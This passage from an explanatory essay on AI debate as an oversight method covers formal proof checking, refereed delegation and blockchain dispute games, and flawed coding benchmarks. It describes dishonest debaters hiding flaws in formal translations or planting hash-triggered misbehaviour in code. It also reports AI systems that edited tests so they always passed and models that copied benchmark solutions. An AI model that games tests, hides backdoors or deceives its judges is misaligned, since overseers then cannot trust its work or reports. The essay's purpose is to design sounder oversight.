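Comparing a formal statement with a claim is itself a leaf judgment, and people make mistakes at it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of the three reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of a random sample of 59 translations. They agreed on only 70% to 75% of 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, with kappa scores between 0.12 and 0.27, only a little better than chance.

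Scores for the same translation could differ widely. The three reviewers gave the one about matrices 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, and the two model judges gave it 6 and 10. A reviewer who didn't know Mathlib's convention about inverses would have had no reason to object to the translation.

In two other cases, most reviewers approved a translation that Lean then showed to be wrong. One of these translations had dropped the condition *a* ≤ *b*, without which the statement is false. So the checker can sometimes help find translation errors, if someone thinks of the right test.

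Of the 227 textbook statements, 18 were false as printed or had lost context when the researchers extracted them. A translator can copy such an error or silently correct it, and reviewers may reject either version. A leaf claim that isn't self-contained would cause the same problem.

As translations improve, a larger share of the objections to them will be mistaken. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 79% of the judge's rejections are right if the system gets 30% of its translations wrong, but only 8% are right if it gets 1% wrong. If an opponent could win a debate merely by casting doubt on the translation, honest debaters who had translated their claims well would therefore often lose.

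### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, all by an unreleased AI model, that form 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalization.

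OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The kernel would have rejected a proof with that error, so OpenAI presumably hadn't fully formalized these arguments. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

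Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the majority that have no Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof.

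If each family has one main result, 42% comes to about 156 results. To rely on their formal proofs, mathematicians have to understand the 156 statements and the definitions behind them, but not the proofs themselves, which saves an enormous amount of reading. But if 4% of the statements are unfaithful, roughly the rate human reviewers found among the translations that Zhang and colleagues' judges had accepted, about six of the 156 proofs establish something other than the claim in the manuscript. The error rate may be higher for research results than for textbook statements, because research results often need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet.

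It isn't clear who compared the Lean statements with the manuscripts. OpenAI worked with an independent group of mathematicians on the release, but the group stressed that its involvement doesn't validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

OpenAI says that people wrote up the arguments for the ten results from August with help from the model that had found them, and that the model then formalized them (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). noze notes that OpenAI marked the proofs "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents reviewed them. A model that misunderstands a concept may translate it wrongly and then approve its own translation.

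### Arguing about the translation

A debate gives the opponent a reason to look for such errors. Suppose one comes down to Alice's claim about the bank account, and she submits her theorem. Lean accepts the proof, so Bob can no longer attack the reasoning, but he can still attack the translation. The best way is to name a case where the translation differs from the claim, such as a balance of $2 and a withdrawal of $3. Lean confirms that the formal statement treats the result as 0. The judge only has to decide whether a customer who has $2 and withdraws $3 is overdrawn, and doesn't need to know what ℕ means.

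Other objections can be divided up in the same way:

| Bob's objection | What Lean settles | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| The proof has a gap | Whether the proof passes and which axioms it uses | Nothing, if the axioms are standard |
| Nothing meets the theorem's conditions | Whether an example from Alice meets them | Whether the claim is about cases like her example |
| The theorem gets a certain case wrong | What the theorem implies about that case | What the claim implies about it |
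| A definition is misleading | What the definition gives for a certain input | Whether the word normally means that |
| Bob has a better translation | Whether Alice can prove that one too | Which translation is right, if she can't |

The last row often gives Alice and Bob a quick way to end their dispute. If Alice can prove Bob's version as well as her own, they no longer need to argue about which is better.

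Showing that two translations are equivalent is harder than it sounds. In logic, any two true statements imply each other, so proving both also proves them equivalent. In this sense, "There are infinitely many primes" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 4". Zhang and colleagues used a method that counts two translations as equivalent only if the proof in each direction uses the other statement. It confirmed 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations and was inconclusive for the other 70.

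The debaters could also compare the claim and the theorem piece by piece. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a method that links parts of a text to parts of the Lean code and labels each link as faithful or not. A debate could come down to whether one such link is faithful. This should make it easy to notice a condition missing from the code. It would help less with the bank account example, because "the balance minus the withdrawal" and `balance - withdrawal` appear to match.

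Zhang and colleagues' AI review somewhat resembled a dispute over a translation. Claude Opus 5.5 used Lean to test each rejected translation and classified it, GPT-6.1 Sol checked the classification, and the two discussed any case where only one of them had found a translation error. On translations that people had already labelled, the review identified 47 of the 57 that most of the labellers considered wrong. The discussions made little difference, since GPT-6.1 Sol's earlier view prevailed in 27 of 28 cases. Neither model had to defend a side, so the review doesn't show how well the method would work against a dishonest debater.

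Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical sub-claims. Such proofs would help most against obfuscated arguments, because the proof checker would reject a flawed step even if neither debater could find it. A dishonest debater could instead hide the flaw in the translation of the claim into formal language. If a theorem depends on 200 new definitions and one is subtly wrong, the other debater has to find it before they can show the judge a case where it matters.

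### Inferences about drugs and contracts

Debaters can use a checker outside mathematics too, as long as people judge the premises. In the drug trial from the section on lost context, the dishonest debater doubled the number of recoveries by using "patients" in two senses. To write the argument in Lean, the debater would have to define the group, and the conclusion would then follow only from the premise that 80% of all 200 people recovered. The checker can't test that premise, but anyone with the results table can see that it is false. Translating the argument into Lean turns a hidden flaw in the inference into a false factual claim that a person can check.

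This works when the premises guarantee the conclusion, but most arguments about science or policy only make their conclusions likely. If two out of three good studies find that a drug works, it doesn't follow logically that it does. Alice can fill the gap with a premise such as "if at least two of the three studies are sound, the drug works", and Lean will then accept the inference. But the judge still has to decide whether that premise is true, which is what the debaters were arguing about.

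Some claims contain words that nobody can define precisely enough for a proof checker. A debater could formalize a contract's payment dates and penalties and prove that the total penalty never exceeds a certain sum. But if the claim is that a clause is harmful to the company, any formal definition of "harmful" would leave out some of what the company cares about, and a dishonest debater would look for clauses that cause harm the definition doesn't cover.

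Software is a better fit. Programmers can prove that a program meets a *specification*, a formal description of what it should do. For a program that sorts a list, the specification must require the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification. A judge can understand both conditions without reading the program, which may be thousands of lines long.

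Such a proof covers only the program as written. In the software debate from the first section, the last dispute was about which version of a library the production system runs. No theorem can settle that, so someone has to look at the server.

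## Settling the last step by running a program

A formal proof can cover every input a program might receive, but running the program is an easier way to find out what it does with one particular input. If a debate comes down to a single run, or a single instruction within a run, a machine can settle it by executing that run or instruction. Blockchain networks already settle disputes this way.

### Two servers and a laptop

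Suppose someone with only a laptop rents two servers to run a long computation, and the servers return different answers. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed how the laptop can find the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. A majority vote would need most of the servers to be honest. The method is called refereed delegation, after the title of the later journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). The researchers also built a prototype for Windows programs and tried it on commercial cloud servers.

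The laptop acts as referee and narrows the disagreement to one step, as in the halving protocol of debate theory. This takes about 40 halvings for a trillion steps. In that protocol, the judge had to look over every state a debater named, including all of the program's memory. Canetti and colleagues avoid this by having the servers send a *hash* of each state, a short fingerprint computed from the data. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same fingerprint.

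*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) explains how a referee who holds only fingerprints of the servers' memory can check a step. Each server hashes every word of its memory, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, forming a Merkle tree. For a memory of about a billion words, the tree has 30 levels. To prove what one word contains, a server sends that word and 30 neighbouring hashes, which the referee uses to recompute the top hash. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 960 bytes, whereas sending the whole memory would take several gigabytes.

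Suppose the servers agree on the fingerprint before a certain step but not after it. The instruction says to add the numbers at addresses 12 and 13 and write the sum to address 14. The referee then does the following:

1. It asks server A for the instruction, the words at the three addresses, and the neighbouring hashes.
2. It checks them against the fingerprint that both servers accepted. The numbers to add turn out to be 5 and 2.
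3. It adds them, puts 7 at address 14, and computes the new fingerprint.
4. If the result matches A's fingerprint, A wins. Otherwise A loses.

Server A can't pretend the numbers were 5 and 3, because the agreed fingerprint matches only the real ones. The referee can also judge this leaf claim without seeing the rest of the computation, since the fingerprint fixes all of the claim's context.

The referee's one check can be a question instead of a program instruction. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), two provers answer a series of questions, and the referee asks a trusted source only the first question on which they disagree. The source must be deterministic, so that it always gives the same answer to the same question. People don't always do this, so one person's answer is weaker evidence about which prover was wrong.

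### A dispute on Arbitrum

Ethereum is a blockchain whose computers all repeat one another's work, which makes large computations expensive. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions separately and reports the results to Ethereum. Since February 2025 it has used a system called BoLD to settle disagreements about those results. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* describes the course of a dispute:

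1. A participant deposits money as a bond and states the result of a batch of transactions.
2. If nobody objects within about a week, the result stands. To object, another participant posts a bond on a different result.
3. The two sides narrow their disagreement to one block of transactions.
4. Within that block, they narrow it to a range of 2^23 instructions (about eight million) and then to a single instruction.
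5. Both sides submit a proof of what that instruction does. A program on Ethereum executes it and rejects the false proof, and the losing side forfeits its bond.

According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), an honest participant needs to send at most about 60 messages to Ethereum. The paper estimates that around $10 billion in assets is at stake.

In Arbitrum's older system, someone could back the correct result and then lose the dispute on purpose. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by making each side commit to a fingerprint of the whole history at the start. Each time the dispute is halved, only one answer fits that history, so an honest participant can take over a correct argument that someone else has abandoned. Cross-examination is meant to hold a debater to one story in a similar way. But a debater arguing about a drug trial can't write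 down every sub-claim before hearing the objections, whereas a computation's intermediate states are all determined in advance.

The system still works only if Ethereum processes messages correctly and at least one honest participant is watching, can pay, and has enough time. The moves take several hours, but Alvarez and colleagues allow about a week more in case an attacker temporarily blocks an honest participant's messages.

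The program that executes the final instruction must also be correct, and a similar network, Optimism, has had trouble with this. *Security Disclosure*, by Offchain Labs, which develops the competing network Arbitrum, reports two flaws in a test version of Optimism's dispute system. An attacker could have used them to get a fraudulent history accepted. Optimism later opened its live system to everyone but restricted it again after two months because audits had found vulnerabilities, according to The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024).

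A bug like this resembles a human judge's blind spot. If the referee executes one rare instruction wrongly, a dishonest participant can try to bring every dispute to that instruction. Optimism and Arbitrum both let people overrule the automatic referee. Optimism's developers now assume that their system contains bugs, according to *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities*, and they can cancel disputes that end wrongly. Arbitrum gives a security council two days to intervene.

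### When honest machines disagree

Refereed delegation also assumes that two honest servers always get the same result. This assumption often fails for neural networks because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips may add in different orders, so a referee could rule against an honest server because of a rounding difference.

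*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents software that makes every machine perform operations in the same order. The software makes training or running a small Llama model about 60% slower on one type of chip. Two servers that use it and disagree about a training run can narrow the dispute to one training step and then to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. A cryptographic proof would let the client use a single untrusted server, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

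If all the servers are dishonest, the referee will accept one of the wrong results. No dispute arises if they all make the same mistake, as two copies of one model could easily do in a debate.

### One failing input

A referee can establish what a program does, but people usually argue about whether it does what it should. Suppose Alice has written a program to send payments to the right bank branch. The last three digits of an account number identify the branch, and the program mistakes branch 000 for a missing value, so it fails on 0.1% of account numbers.

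Running 100 tests with random account numbers would miss the fault about 90% of the time, since 0.999^100 is about 0.90. A 95% chance of catching it would require about 3,000 tests. But if Bob reads the code and notices how it handles zeros, he can name an account number ending in 000, and the judge has to run the program only once.

Whoever writes a fixed test suite has to guess where a program might fail. Debate adds to testing by letting Bob study the finished program before he chooses an input, and by rewarding him if the program fails on it. The leaf claim becomes "the program gives the wrong result for this input".

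If Bob finds no failing input, the judge learns much less. No single run can show that a program works for every input, and how much Bob's failure counts as evidence depends on how well he searched. A dishonest Alice can exploit this by writing a program that misbehaves only when the hash of its input equals a certain value. She gets that value by hashing an input she chose, and Bob can't feasibly recover the input from the hash. He can point to the suspicious line, but then someone has to judge whether it has a legitimate purpose.

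### What should the output have been?

Even when Bob names an input and the program runs, someone has to say whether the output is right. In software testing, a *test oracle* is whatever makes that decision, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is the *test oracle problem*. (This is not the human oracle of debate theory.)

Sometimes a judge can work out a program's correct output with simple arithmetic. A user of SymPy, a mathematics library, complained that one of its functions left out a solution. The function should list the numbers whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, that remainder is 0, so 0 belongs on the list. A judge can confirm this without reading the library's code.

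Another complaint concerned a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The tool ignored notes in the code about what type of value a variable holds, and the user wanted the diagram to show them, as in "a : String". Whether it should depends on what the tool is for and what its developers have promised, so nobody can calculate the answer.

Both complaints became problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems for AI models. For each problem, a model gets a complaint and the code it refers to, and tries to repair the code. Some tests, which the model never sees, then check whether the repair resolves the complaint, and other unseen tests check that the rest of the code still works. Three engineers reviewed each problem before it entered the set.

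### How often the tests are wrong

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the problems (about 82).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. The tests for the diagram tool, for example, load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the complaint. A correct repair that calls the function something else fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. The SymPy tests covered three complaints, but the model was given only one.

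The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were the 138 out of 500 that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct repairs can make a model keep failing, so they should be more common in this group. If none of the other 362 problems had faulty tests, the rate for all 500 would be about 16%.

The true rate is probably higher than that. A model that saw the developers' repair during training may use the exact name that a faulty test requires, so even a problem that o3 solved every time could have such a test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and for one of them its reasoning included a required parameter that it seemed to remember from the software's release notes. The selection also tends to miss tests that accept wrong repairs, since these make a problem easier to pass.

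In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI looked for both kinds of fault in the 731 public problems of a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 problems. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public set), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the whole public set is broken, though this could be too low if the filter missed many faults.

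For 9.4% of the public problems, the fault engineers named most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The agents put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI also reports that the leading models' pass rate had risen to 80.3%. If 30% of the problems are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

A debate could correct some of these faults. When a repair fails because of a function's name, Alice can reply that the complaint didn't specify that name, and the judge can check this by reading it. When the tests check too little, Bob can supply an input they don't cover. Neither remedy helps if the complaint is so vague that engineers reasonably disagree about what it requires.

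### Passing without solving

Weak tests become more harmful when a model makes many attempts and keeps only those that pass. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 2% of incorrect ones. If half of the attempts are correct, only about 2% of the accepted programs are wrong. But if the task is hard and only 1% of the attempts are correct, about two-thirds of the accepted programs are wrong. Training on the accepted programs then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever let the wrong ones pass.

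Li and colleagues describe AI systems that, in slightly misconfigured training environments, edited the tests so that they always passed. Citing 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, they add that some of these systems also became dishonest and harmful in settings unrelated to programming.

Developers can prevent this trick by running the tests where the model can't change them. In a debate, they should also make Alice submit her final program before Bob chooses his input, so she can't write a special case for it. But training would still reward her for faults that Bob can't find. Random tests remain useful because they catch frequent faults even when Bob overlooks them.

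Tests can also measure something other than what people want to know. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The copied code may have been good enough for someone who only wants working software, but the ranking was meant to measure whether the models could solve the problems themselves.

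### Which claims can a run settle?

Many claims sound as though a computer could settle them when a run provides only part of the answer:

| Claim | What a run shows | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| This computation ends in that state | Whether it does | Nothing, if honest machines always agree |
| The program gives a wrong result for this input | The result it gives | What the result should be |
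| The program works for every input | A fault, if someone names a failing input | How much it means that Bob found none |
| The new version is faster | Its speed on certain inputs and machines | Which inputs and machines matter |
| The model can solve this problem | Whether its code passes the tests | Whether the tests are sound and the model copied the code |
| The tax cut will create jobs | What an economic simulation predicts | Whether the economy works like the simulation |

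Before the program runs, the judge can ask both debaters which result would make them concede. If they name a result that one run can produce, that run can settle the claim. In the payment example, Alice would concede if the payment for account 4821000 didn't reach branch 000. But in the tax cut dispute, Bob could accept all of the simulation's output and still deny that the cut will create jobs, because he rejects the simulation's assumptions about how employers behave.

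The same question can improve a leaf claim that looks easy to check. In the software debate, looking up the library's version number gives the wrong answer if someone has patched the library without changing the number. But if both debaters agree on what the disputed function should return for the input in question, the judge can run the function on the production server and check whether the output matches.
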